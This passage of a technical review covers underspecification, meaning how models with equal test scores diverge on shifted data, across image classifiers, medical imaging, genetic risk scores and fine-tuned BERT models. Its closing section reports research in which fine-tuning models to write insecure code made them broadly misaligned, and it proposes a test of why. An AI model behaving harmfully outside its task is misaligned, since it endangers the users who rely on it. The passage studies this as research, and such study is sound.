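The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on clean ones. Sampling error can't explain this, because its standard deviation would be only about 0.2 percentage points with 50,000 test images. The spread depends heavily on the corruption, and for brightness it is only two or three times that on clean images. In their 2021 summary, D'Amour and Heller write that performance on some tests varied by "orders of magnitude" more than on the standard one, but the largest ratio in these results is a little over one order of magnitude.

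Accuracy on clean images did not predict accuracy on any of the corrupted sets. The confidence intervals for these correlations all included zero, but with 50 and 30 models they are too wide to rule out a moderate correlation.

The ObjectNet spread is smaller, about twice the clean-image spread for ResNet-50 and five times for BiT. To test whether it was systematic, D'Amour and colleagues calculated how much accuracy would vary among the copies if errors were random. The actual variation on ObjectNet was much larger than that (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and below 0.001 for BiT), while the variation on clean ImageNet was about what chance would produce (p = 0.20 and 0.47). For BiT, ImageNet accuracy partly predicted ObjectNet accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Pairs of BiT copies disagreed on 6.4% of ImageNet photographs and 25.3% of ObjectNet ones. Part of that increase comes from the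 higher error rate on ObjectNet, which leaves more room for disagreement.

BiT's extra data and size improved accuracy on every test but didn't reliably reduce the spread among copies, which fell for pixelated images and more than doubled for images with altered contrast. The two models' spreads are hard to compare because of how the 30 BiT copies were made. They all share the same pretrained network, which should narrow their spread, but D'Amour and colleagues also used three different schemes for drawing their starting weights, which may widen it.

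These results show that a model's performance on the clean test set does not determine how well it performs on corrupted images. They don't show which features the better copies relied on, so we can't say that one copy learned the intended rule and another learned a shortcut.

### Retinas and skin

The medical image models are more relevant to use in clinics, but there is less evidence about them. One detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye from the United States and India. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies that differed only in random initialisation and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They scored the copies by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one.

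The ten AUC values varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set, but the new camera's set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary set. If the copies were equally good and made independent errors, the smaller set alone would make the spread about 3.6 times as wide. A z-test comparing the two standard deviations gave z = 2.47 and a one-sided p-value of 0.007. As D'Amour and colleagues describe it, this test allows for uncertainty in each standard deviation, but it can show only that the two differ, which a smaller test set tends to cause anyway.

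The difference between the calibration curves is harder to attribute to sample size. A calibration curve plots the probability that a model gives against how often the disease is actually present. D'Amour and colleagues show the curves of two copies, which nearly coincide for each of the four camera types in the training data but clearly separate for the new one. A clinic that refers every patient above a fixed probability could refer quite different numbers of patients depending on the seed. Two copies are enough to show that this can happen, but not how often.

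The other model identifies skin conditions in clinical photographs. Ten copies, again differing only in the starting weights of the layer added for fine-tuning, had similar overall accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues scored them separately for each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Accuracy varied more between copies for some skin types than it did overall, especially for types II and IV.

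To check whether small group sizes explained this, they shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images many times and recalculated the variation for each random group.

| Skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV shows more variation than random groups of the same size usually would. Even that is weak evidence, because four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time if there were no effect. D'Amour and colleagues call these p-values exploratory. According to D'Amour and Heller, some skin types may also be mislabelled, because laypeople trained by dermatologists estimated them from the photographs.

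Even if the skin result held up, it would not be an exact tie. People with type IV skin made up about a fifth of the test set, so the copies would give different answers on inputs from the training distribution. An engineer could find the difference by breaking down the ordinary test score by skin type, and more training images of type IV skin might reduce it. For the new camera, by contrast, more images from the old cameras would not help an engineer choose between the copies.

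### Genetic risk scores

The genetic experiment has much larger numbers and an understandable cause. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from many genetic variants, each with its own weight. Variants close together on a chromosome are often inherited together, so it is hard to tell which one affects the trait. Researchers usually group highly correlated variants into clusters and use one from each.

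D'Amour and colleagues used this ambiguity to build many near-equal predictors of eye pressure, which helps doctors assess the risk of glaucoma. In data from the UK Biobank, a large health study, they found 4,054 variants associated with eye pressure and grouped them into 129 clusters. They built 1,000 sets of variants, each containing one variant from every cluster. A standard program, PLINK, selected the first set, and they drew the other 999 at random. They fitted a linear model for each set, with age, sex and body mass index as additional inputs, on data from 82,309 British participants. They tested each model on 9,662 other British participants and 14,898 participants whose genetic profile lay further from the British average.

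All 1,000 predictors did about equally well on the British test set, but their errors on the non-British set were larger and varied far more. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.20. PLINK's choice was among the better predictors for British participants but no better than the rest for non-British participants. Choosing the predictor with the best British score would therefore barely improve the odds of getting one that works well on the non-British set.

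The cause resembles a shortcut fitting the training data as well as the intended rule. Suppose one variant in a cluster raises eye pressure, and its neighbour has no effect but nearly always accompanies it. In a British sample, either variant can be used to predict eye pressure. In a population where the two are less often inherited together, the score that uses the neighbour will be wrong more often. The experiment did not establish which variants are causal, and it covers only one trait. But the predictors are linear models, so the effect does not require neural networks or random starting weights.

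The results for genetic scores and corrupted photographs give the strongest evidence of the four, because each has many test cases and a spread well beyond chance. The retinal result is suggestive, and the skin result would need a larger study to confirm it. The same paper found that the seed affects how much BERT language models rely on gender stereotypes.

### New hospitals and new scanners

Independent work on pathology images soon found a larger effect than either of the medical imaging examples. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for shifts between training and test data, includes Camelyon17, a dataset of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals that stain and scan their samples differently. It reports results for one network architecture trained with ten random seeds. Accuracy was consistent across seeds on new images from the training hospitals, but at an unseen hospital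 its standard deviation was 6.4 percentage points.

Accuracy on images from that hospital was much higher when the training data included some of its images, so they were not simply harder. Accuracy at a second unseen hospital, which the researchers used for validation, didn't reliably predict which runs would do well at the first. The benchmark's maintainers therefore ask for ten seeds on this dataset instead of the usual three.

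*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compares many architectures and seeds on Camelyon17. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the unseen hospital. Teney and colleagues interpret the variation between seeds as severe underspecification. However, images from the same slide or hospital resemble each other, so thousands of test images may carry only as much information as far fewer independent images, which could increase the variation. *Accuracy on the Line* tested this idea on ordinary photographs and found that shrinking the effective size of the test set increases the variation.

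Recent medical studies that train a model with several seeds mostly find that the runs score similarly on the original test set and differ more on data from elsewhere, though each study uses only a few runs. In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) trained a network four times to grade diabetic retinopathy on APTOS, a set of retinal photographs from several clinics. They measured agreement with the reference grades using a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large errors more than small ones. The four runs averaged 0.882 on APTOS test images, with a standard deviation of 0.009, and 0.410 on Messidor-2, an independent collection, with a standard deviation of 0.057.

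That is about six times the spread, and here the new test set is the larger one, with 1,744 images against 366. The difference is therefore unlikely to come from a shortage of test images, which was the main doubt about the earlier retinal experiment. Depending on the seed, the network detected between 16% and 35% of the Messidor-2 patients who needed referral. The run that Boumeshed and colleagues had used for their main results was the best of the four on Messidor-2, so reporting only that run would have made the network look better than it usually is.

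*Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation* describes a network that outlines polyps, growths in the bowel, in medical images. Its score is the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines from 0 to 1. Across five training runs with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the score was 0.005 and 0.006 on the two datasets that the network trained on, and 0.014 and 0.020 on two others. As in the retinal study, scores varied more on the other datasets, but the increase was smaller. With five runs, one of these standard deviations could easily be up to about 2.5 times another by chance, so the 0.020 is better evidence of a real increase than the 0.014.

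*Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* (2026) compares two systems for outlining brain tumours on BraTS-Africa, a set of scans outside their training data. For the tumour core, changing only the random seed of one component changed the score by as much as switching from one system to the other. For the whole tumour, the seed's effect was far smaller than the gap between the systems. Whether a pipeline is underspecified can therefore depend on which part of its output one measures.

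*Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) reports an exception in a model that answers questions about liver CT scans, trained with three seeds. Accuracy averaged 66.5% on the internal test set and 52.2% on the external one, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.47 points. Accuracy fell by about the same amount in every run. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to six times it, so this result is at most weak evidence against the pattern.

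Some studies vary the seed but don't compare seeds on external data. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) reports results for three seeds on internal retinal images but uses a single seed for all the external datasets. That design can't show whether the seed matters more on new data.

The main experiments in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 models, 50 for each combination of five kinds of medical image and four architectures. The 50 copies differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. Their accuracy did not differ significantly in 19 of the 20 combinations, and in the other, two copies were slightly worse. The copies still disagreed on individual images. The share of images on which they did not all agree ranged from 1.2%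 for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

All of these tests used images from the training distribution, so they are evidence of predictive multiplicity and don't show how the models behave at new hospitals. They do show a problem with the protocol's second step. On breast ultrasound, copies of one architecture differed in accuracy by up to 16 percentage points, but the test set was too small for the statistical test to tell them apart. Models judged to have equal test scores may be equally good, or there may be too few images to detect a difference.

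The same uncertainty affects claims that a new method beats an old one. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that if two runs of one model can differ significantly, a significant difference between two models may be weak evidence that one is better. The paper adds the variance between random seeds to a calculation of how often such claims are false.

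### When every run gets worse

A fall in accuracy at a new hospital does not by itself show underspecification. In the retinal study by Boumeshed and colleagues, agreement fell by 0.47 on average on Messidor-2, about eight times the standard deviation between seeds. The seed affected how badly each run did, but all four did badly, and the best reached only 0.455. Messidor-2 differs from the original collection in cameras, patients and possibly grading standards, and the study could not separate these causes. Refitting the grade thresholds with labels from Messidor-2 raised the main run from 0.455 to 0.583, so about a third of its loss came from the placement of those thresholds.

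*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested several architectures across public chest X-ray datasets and found that the loss in performance depended more on the choice of training and test datasets than on the architecture. It did not compare random seeds. We would expect a loss common to all architectures if the training data contained a shortcut that predicts better within them than the intended rule, as surgical ink does for skin cancer, but differences in labelling or equipment could also cause it.

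Comparing whole pipelines can help separate the two explanations. Boumeshed and colleagues cite a study by Sheng and co-workers that used the same two retinal collections. Its model had a similar score on APTOS (0.896) but a higher one on Messidor-2 (0.642). This suggests that a model can do better on Messidor-2 without losing accuracy on APTOS, and so that the poor result is not purely structural. The comparison is loose, because Sheng and co-workers used higher-resolution images and adjusted their thresholds on APTOS validation data.

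D'Amour and colleagues tested a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. Doctors order routine blood tests in the morning and extra ones when they are worried, so the time and type of a test partly reflect a doctor's judgement. The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, using five random seeds for each of three network types. They then altered the records in the test set by shifting the time of day and deleting blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The gap between the best and worst versions grew modestly, from about 1.2 points to between 1.6 and 2.0, depending on the time of day.

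Individual warnings changed far more. Moving early-morning records to the evening and deleting the extra tests removed 1,700 warnings from one copy and 1,663 from another that differed just in the seed, but only 646 warnings were removed from both.

When D'Amour and colleagues trained a copy without the time of day, it scored 36.8 on the ordinary test set, compared with 34.6 to 36.6 for the 15 original copies. The recorded time gave no advantage on that test set, which suggests a tie between the shortcut and the intended rule rather than a structural failure. But the removal was incomplete, because the network could still predict the time of day from the remaining data with 85% accuracy.

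## Seed-to-seed differences in fine-tuned language models

Language models had shown the same pattern before D'Amour and colleagues looked for it in models trained on photographs and retinal images. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, in almost exactly the same way. The copies had nearly identical scores on new examples from the training distribution, but their scores on one part of a stress test ranged from 0 to 66.2%.

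### A hundred copies of BERT

The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For the premise "You outwitted me" and the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me", the right answer is contradiction. The examples came from MNLI, a public collection of such pairs.

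In natural language inference, the intended rule is to judge by meaning whether a premise entails a hypothesis. A shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. This often works, because a sentence made from the premise's words often restates part of it. But the shortcut fails when the premise is "The teacher thanked the student" and the hypothesis is "The student thanked the teacher", which uses the same words but does not follow from the premise.

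McCoy, Linzen and Ellie Pavlick had earlier built a stress test called HANS. The word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer on some of its pairs and the wrong answer on others. HANS also covers two narrower shortcuts, which are to assume that the premise entails any unbroken run of its words or any complete grammatical unit within it.

BERT turns a pair of sentences into a list of numbers, and a small classifier on top turns that list into one of the three labels. All 100 copies started with the same pretrained BERT weights and differed only in the classifier's initial random weights and the order of the training examples. Fine-tuning then adjusted all the weights over three passes through the data.

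All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs. The table shows their accuracy on the HANS pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would score 50%, because HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into one label, leaving two.

| Sentence type | A wrong inference of this type | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | "The teacher thanked the student", so "The student thanked the teacher" | 0% | 19% | 66% |
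| Prepositional phrase | "The cook behind the waiter saw the guests", so "The guests saw the waiter" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | "The nurse called the pilot who the singer knew", so "The pilot called the singer" | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | "The guards saw the thief and the driver", so "The thief saw the driver" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | "The boy was helped by the girl", so "The boy helped the girl" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

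Sampling error can't account for this spread. The standard deviation on the swapped pairs was 17 percentage points, and a test of only 100 sentences would add about four points of sampling error.

No copy learned the intended rule. The best copy on the swapped pairs was only modestly better than guessing, and every copy failed almost completely on the passives. All the copies relied on the shortcut, though to different degrees, whereas some of the parentheses networks checked nesting almost perfectly. Most of the variation was confined to the word-overlap pairs. On pairs built to defeat the two narrower shortcuts, the copies averaged 5% and 13%, and the best scored 14% and 24%. This uniform failure could mean that the pretrained network strongly favours the shortcut, or that the shortcut fits MNLI better than the intended rule.

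### Why this is probably a near tie

Li and colleagues removed every distinguishing example from the parentheses data, but nobody filtered MNLI this way. In the premise of one held-out pair, a traveller leaves one animal behind and borrows another. The hypothesis swaps the animals' names. The pair is labelled "contradiction", and all 100 copies got it wrong. The training examples came from the same source, so they presumably include some similar pairs, and a model that judged by meaning should reach a slightly lower loss than one that relied on word overlap.

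Using the shortcut may lower a copy's MNLI score too little to notice. Suppose the shortcut and the intended rule disagree on one pair in 1,000. A copy that got all of those pairs wrong would lose 0.1 percentage points, or about ten of the 9,815 held-out pairs, while the scores of the 100 copies covered a range of 1.2 points. An engineer who picked the copy with the best MNLI score would therefore learn almost nothing about whether it used the shortcut. The few such pairs in the training data may also do little to teach the intended rule if the network memorises them.

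The word-overlap rule also doesn't apply when the hypothesis contains words missing from the premise, as many MNLI hypotheses do. All the copies must therefore have learned much more than the shortcut, and most of it was the same. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the held-out sentence pairs. All 100 were right on 6,526 pairs and all 100 were wrong on 526, which together make up 72% of the set.

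### How much of a score difference is noise

Equal test scores are part of the definition of underspecification, so it matters whether a gap of a point between two seeds is real. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, gives a way to find out. Suppose that a share ε_i of the training runs gets test example i wrong, and that a run's error on one example doesn't affect its chance of an error on another. With n test examples, the accuracy of the runs then has a variance of

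(1/n²) × [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)],

even if every run would be equally accurate on an unlimited test set. If the measured variance is larger than this, the excess, multiplied by n/(n − 1), estimates how much the true accuracy of the runs varies.

Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Their accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of their true accuracy was only 0.033 points. The seed that did best on one half of the test set did no better than average on the other half.

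For tasks with two labels, Jordan proves a simpler formula, in which the variance of the noise is about the error rate divided by twice the number of test examples. It applies when the true accuracy barely varies between runs and the runs are well calibrated as a group, meaning that when 30% of them choose a label, it is right about 30% of the time. With a 10% error rate and 1,000 test examples, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so two seeds whose scores differ by a point may well be equally good.

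A similar calculation for the BERT copies uses their agreement rate. Two copies disagree on 6.9% of held-out pairs, so the average of ε_i(1 − ε_i) is at most half of that, 3.45%, and the noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points. The best and worst of 100 normally distributed scores typically differ by about five standard deviations, which here would be 0.9 points. The actual gap was 1.2 points, so noise can explain most of the differences in the MNLI scores, though perhaps not all.

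Noise explains much less of the difference between seeds when the test data differ from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet and estimated the standard deviation of their true accuracy at 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257 points on sketches. The larger spread on sketches agrees with the results for corrupted photographs and pathology slides, but Jordan has no explanation for it.

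Some fine-tuning runs differ in accuracy even on in-distribution test data. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a dataset for recognising paraphrases. The smaller model's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, and the estimated standard deviation of the real differences between runs was 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Subtracting the variances leaves about 0.8 points of noise for each model, so nearly all the larger model's extra spread came from real differences between runs.

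An engineer can find the larger model's better runs with an ordinary validation set, so the variation between its runs isn't underspecification. Earlier researchers traced this variation to unstable fine-tuning and suggested remedies such as raising the learning rate gradually at the start. The retraining protocol can therefore separate different learned rules from noise only if it accounts for noise on both the ordinary test and the stress test. When it does, the BERT copies tested on HANS come close to meeting the protocol's conditions.

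### Two basins

The copies that did badly on HANS and the copies that did better also ended up in different regions of weight space. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took the 100 networks that McCoy and colleagues had published and calculated the loss along the straight line between pairs of them. If two networks have weights θ_A and θ_B, each point on the line is a network with weights αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, where α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two originals. The height of the barrier between the networks is

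max over α of [L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)],

where L is the loss. A barrier of zero means that the loss on the line never rises above the weighted average of the losses at its ends.

Juneja and colleagues compared the five copies that did best on the word-overlap pairs with the five that did worst. Loss stayed low along lines between the weights of copies in the same group, but rose along lines from one group to the other. Each group therefore lies in its own low-loss region, which they call a basin. They measured loss on held-out MNLI pairs, so this rise appeared without any HANS examples in the loss calculation.

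They then sorted the copies into two clusters, measuring the distance between two networks by the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between them. A copy's position relative to the clusters predicted its accuracy on the word-overlap pairs. The sharpness of its minimum (how steeply the loss rises around its weights) predicted this accuracy much less well. This counts against the idea that networks at flat minima are the ones that learned the intended rule. Singular learning theory gives no reason to expect that either, since λ depends only on the training distribution.

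Copies in the larger cluster, which did better on word overlap, tended to do worse on the pairs built to defeat the grammatical-unit shortcut. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger cluster is sensitive to grammar but relies on a shortcut that uses it, while the smaller one treats sentences more like unordered sets of words. The clusters therefore differed in which shortcut they used at least as much as in whether they used a shortcut or the intended rule, and a researcher who tested only word overlap would have missed the larger cluster's shortcut.

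The two basins may not perform equally well in distribution. Juneja and colleagues report that the two clusters' MNLI scores differ significantly, which is consistent with a near tie. They also note that basin membership could reflect in-distribution behaviour instead of out-of-distribution behaviour.

Networks also tend to stay in their basin. In a second experiment, Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to recognise duplicate questions from the website Quora and again found two clusters, which predicted accuracy on questions with rearranged words. During further training, some networks near the boundary drifted from the word-overlap cluster into the better one, while those near the centre of either cluster moved closer to it. Longer training would therefore not have moved most of the word-overlap models into the better cluster, and an engineer might be able to detect early in the run which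 cluster a model is heading for.

This differs from the invented loss u²v⁴, where a network could move from the shortcut to the intended rule without its loss rising. A barrier on the straight line doesn't prove that every path has one. Earlier work on other networks generally found curved paths along which the loss stays low, but the Quora networks didn't seem to follow any such path out of the centre of a cluster.

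The ten best and ten worst of the same 100 copies differ mostly in the last layers of the network. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the early layers of one copy from these two groups to the later layers of another. When the join came early in the network, the combined model was almost as accurate on MNLI as the originals, whichever copies they used. When the first copy supplied more than about three-quarters of the layers, the combined model lost a significant amount of accuracy if the copies came from different groups, but almost none if they came from the same group. All the copies began from the same pretrained weights, and this result suggests that they kept similar early layers and diverged in how the final layers used them.

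### Gender and occupation

McCoy and colleagues started every fine-tuning run from the same pretrained weights, so their experiment could not test how much the pretraining seed matters. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* varied both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. The researchers pretrained five copies of a larger BERT (340 million parameters) on the same text and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, giving 100 models for each task.

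One task was to score how similar two sentences are in meaning, and each of the 100 models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The other was to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to, and accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%.

To measure reliance on gender stereotypes in the similarity task, D'Amour and colleagues compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". The difference between the two similarity scores shows whether a model associates the occupation with women or with men, and it would average zero for a model with no such association. They correlated this difference across many occupations with the percentage of women in each, according to US labour statistics. For pronouns, they compared how strongly a model linked the same occupation to "she" and to "he".

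The correlation with the labour statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 in the similarity task and from 0.26 to 0.51 in the pronoun task, depending only on the seeds. In earlier work on pronouns, the correlations for quite different types of model ranged from 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seeds of one model produced about as much variation as changing the type of model.

The more accurate models were not clearly more or less stereotyped. The rank correlation between accuracy and reliance on gender was 0.21 in the similarity task and 0.08 in the pronoun task, and both 95% confidence intervals extended to zero or below. An engineer could therefore choose a less stereotyped copy with little loss of accuracy, but could not identify it from its accuracy.

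The five pretrained models also differed before any fine-tuning. On StereoSet, a benchmark that tests whether a language model prefers stereotyped completions of a sentence, their overall scores spanned 3.35 points. The top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020 spanned a smaller range, even though they differed in size, design and training data. But a range over only five models is a poor estimate of how much pretraining runs usually vary.

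D'Amour and colleagues also repeated the inference experiment with their 100 models. MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, and its rank correlation with the HANS score was 0.07. HANS scores were nearly uncorrelated with scores on a separate set of stress tests, which tested how models handle difficulties such as spelling errors and negation.

### Pretraining seed or fine-tuning seed

Fine-tuning each pretrained model many times lets researchers separate the variation due to the pretraining seed from the variation due to the fine-tuning seed. D'Amour and colleagues report F statistics, which compare the variation between groups of runs with the variation inside each group. When each pretrained model has k fine-tuned copies, the pretraining seed accounts for about (F − 1)/(F + k − 1) of the variance. For the gender measure in the similarity task, F is 9.66 and k is 20, so the share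 is 8.66/28.66, or about 30%.

| Measure | Pretrained models × fine-tuning runs | Share from the pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| Gender correlation, sentence similarity | 5 × 20 | 30% |
| Gender correlation, pronouns | 5 × 20 | 26% |
| HANS accuracy | 5 × 20 | 16% |

The rest of the variation, 70% or more, was between fine-tuning runs of the same pretrained model. These shares are rough because there were only five pretrained models, and D'Amour and colleagues warn that the data probably don't meet the usual assumptions of an F-test.

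Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found the opposite balance in a synthetic setting where they could pretrain far more models. Their world has 5,175 cities on a flat map, split into the Americas and the rest of the world. The pretraining text gives only relations between cities, such as the distance between two of them. It identifies each city by a number and leaves out the coordinates, so a model has to infer the cities' locations from these relations. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers on this text, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data.

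They then fine-tuned every model on the new task of giving the angle between a line joining two cities and a line joining two others. In each fine-tuning example, all four cities came from the same part of the world. The stress test mixed cities from the two parts, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle. Random guessing scores 6%, and always giving the most common answer scores 10%.

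The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but peak accuracy on the mixed cities during fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park count a model as having generalised at all only if it exceeds 20.5%, and 216 of the 278 models never did. Only 15 reached 30%. Median accuracy on new questions of the type the models had trained on was 89%, and many models that failed on the mixed cities did well on these questions.

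A small difference in loss doesn't explain the result. Yang and Park rewound 266 of the models to the point in pretraining where each first reached the same loss, to within 0.005, and fine-tuned them from there. Accuracy on the mixed cities still ranged from 8% to 45%. Models with lower final loss did somewhat better on average, but only two of the 27 with the lowest loss were among the 15 best at generalising.

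Seven of the pretrained models were fine-tuned 14 times each to measure the effect of the fine-tuning seed. The two best models always scored above 31%, and the two worst never reached 10%. The three borderline models were much less predictable, with one scoring anywhere from 9% to 31%.

The pretraining seed accounted for 90% of the variance in this experiment, but Yang and Park had chosen the seven models to cover the whole range, which inflates that share. When they repeated the test with 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tuning runs each, the share was 74%, still far above the 16% to 30% for BERT.

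The two experiments may differ in what the pretrained model already represents. Every copy of BERT can represent who did what to whom to some extent, and fine-tuning determines how far the classifier relies on that information. In the city world, a model that hasn't arranged the cities in a way that suits the angle task may be unable to answer questions about mixed cities with any fine-tuning seed. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

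When a pretraining seed scores well, neither its starting weights nor its data order explains the score alone. Yang and Park took ten seeds and combined the starting weights of each with the data order of every other one. A seed's original score did not predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other starting weights. An engineer therefore could not count on reusing a "lucky" set of starting weights on new data.

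### Telling the models apart before they fail

Both the good and the bad models fit the fine-tuning data, so Yang and Park looked inside them for signs of the difference. Before fine-tuning, they gave each pretrained model questions from the angle task and fitted a linear probe, a simple formula for predicting the right answer from the model's internal activations. The probe needed only questions about cities from the same part of the world.

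The 27 models on which the probe worked best included seven of the 15 good ones, where a random choice of 27 would include one or two. But the correlation between the probe's score and accuracy on the mixed cities after ordinary fine-tuning was only 0.32. General measures of how the model had arranged the cities correlated even less with that accuracy, at most 0.16 in either direction.

Penalising changes to the activations after the fifth of the model's six layers during fine-tuning gave a more useful sign of which models would generalise. Under ordinary fine-tuning, a model with an unsuitable arrangement of cities could rework its layers until it fitted the training questions. With the penalty, most such models could no longer fit them. Accuracy on ordinary held-out questions then ranged from 10% to 86%, and a threshold of 70% separated the models that generalised from the others fairly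 reliably, without any mixed-city questions. Engineers rarely get a signal like this from in-distribution data, and it requires a penalty strong enough to stop the bad models from fitting the training questions but weak enough to let the good ones fit them.

### Copying a model's activations or its answers

Yang and Park also tested whether the activations cause the difference. They chose one of the best models as a teacher and two poor models as recipients. In one version, they continued pretraining each recipient on ordinary text while pulling its fifth-layer activations towards the teacher's, and kept pulling during fine-tuning. In the other version, the recipient learned to match the teacher's predictions of the next symbol.

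Copying the activations raised the two recipients' accuracy on the mixed cities from 10% and 7% to 28% and 27%. Copying the predictions resulted in 7% for both, even though it moved the recipients' predictions closer to the teacher's. Before the experiment, teacher and recipient already agreed on the most likely next symbol 81% of the time. Two models can therefore behave very similarly on the pretraining data and still respond differently to the same fine-tuning, so comparing their answers on that data would not show which is better to fine-tune.

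The gain depended on the teacher. Across 274 teacher models for one recipient, the recipient's accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with the teacher's own accuracy under the activation penalty.

Copying the activations still left most answers wrong. In a separate version of the setup, Yang and Park gave the model every city's true coordinates throughout training, which raised accuracy on mixed cities from 17% to 90%. Giving it the coordinates of the wrong cities left accuracy at 17%. The right geometry is therefore enough to solve the task, but Yang and Park could not identify which property of a learned representation makes it good or bad.

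Fine-tuning can also fail to make up for missing pretraining data. When no pretraining statement linked a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, none of 30 fine-tuning runs generalised to cases that mixed the two groups. Adding linking statements after pretraining didn't help in any of 25 runs. Copying the activations of a teacher model that had seen such statements during pretraining raised accuracy to 32%.

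### Larger language models

Yang and Park's city experiments use a synthetic world, and they checked only the copying result in real language models. They used Pythia models of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, each with ten public versions that differ only in the pretraining seed. They fine-tuned these models on facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. In the stress test, the models had to name a person's country after learning the person's city and that city's country only as separate facts.

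Accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 21% to 32% across the smaller model's ten versions and from 30% to 54% across the larger model's. In the smaller model, copying the tenth-layer activations of a strong version into the weakest raised its accuracy from 22% to 40%. A control that penalised changes to the weakest version's own activations gave 26%. In the larger model, copying beat the control in 22 of the 24 settings that used deep layers, but copying from early layers did not help.

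Each of these figures is the best of 24 evaluations during a run, so all are somewhat too high. One of the two strong versions in the larger model, which Yang and Park had chosen for its score under the activation penalty, scored only 30% under ordinary fine-tuning, no better than the weakest recipient. A single fine-tuning score is therefore not a reliable measure of a pretrained model's quality.

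Larger models did not vary less between seeds in either comparison of sizes. The ten versions of the larger Pythia model covered about twice the range of the smaller one, and the larger BERT was far less stable than the smaller one in Jordan's experiment. Both comparisons involve models with hundreds of millions of parameters at most, fine-tuned on one task each. Van der Wal and co-workers examined fifty pretraining runs of Pythia models in 2025 and found that runs with different seeds typically reach similar loss and similar performance on later tasks. That is compatible with the other results, because the models in those experiments also had similar ordinary scores. None of these experiments measured whether larger pretrained models rely less on shortcuts.

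### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a language model's behaviour far outside that task. Betley and co-workers fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they became broadly misaligned, behaving harmfully in settings unrelated to code. The training data fit at least two rules. A model could write insecure code when asked for code and otherwise behave as before, or it could behave harmfully everywhere. Both rules produce insecure code in response to a request for code, so telling them apart requires asking the model about something else.

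If the training data contain only requests for code, the two rules can in principle give the same answer to every request, just as counting and nesting do for the parentheses. Even then, the networks trained to follow each rule fit the data equally well only if they give the insecure code the same probability. Fine-tuning may reach a lower loss through a broad change than through a narrow one, in which case the result would be closer to a structural failure.

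One way to check whether a narrow rule fits the insecure code as well as a broad one is to fine-tune a copy of the model with a penalty for changing its answers to unrelated questions, then compare its loss on the code with that of a copy fine-tuned without the penalty. If the losses match, both rules fit the data equally well, and the preference for the broad one comes from the pretrained model and the training method. If the penalised copy has a higher loss, the broad rule fits better, and even a small gap per example would favour it more strongly as the data grow.

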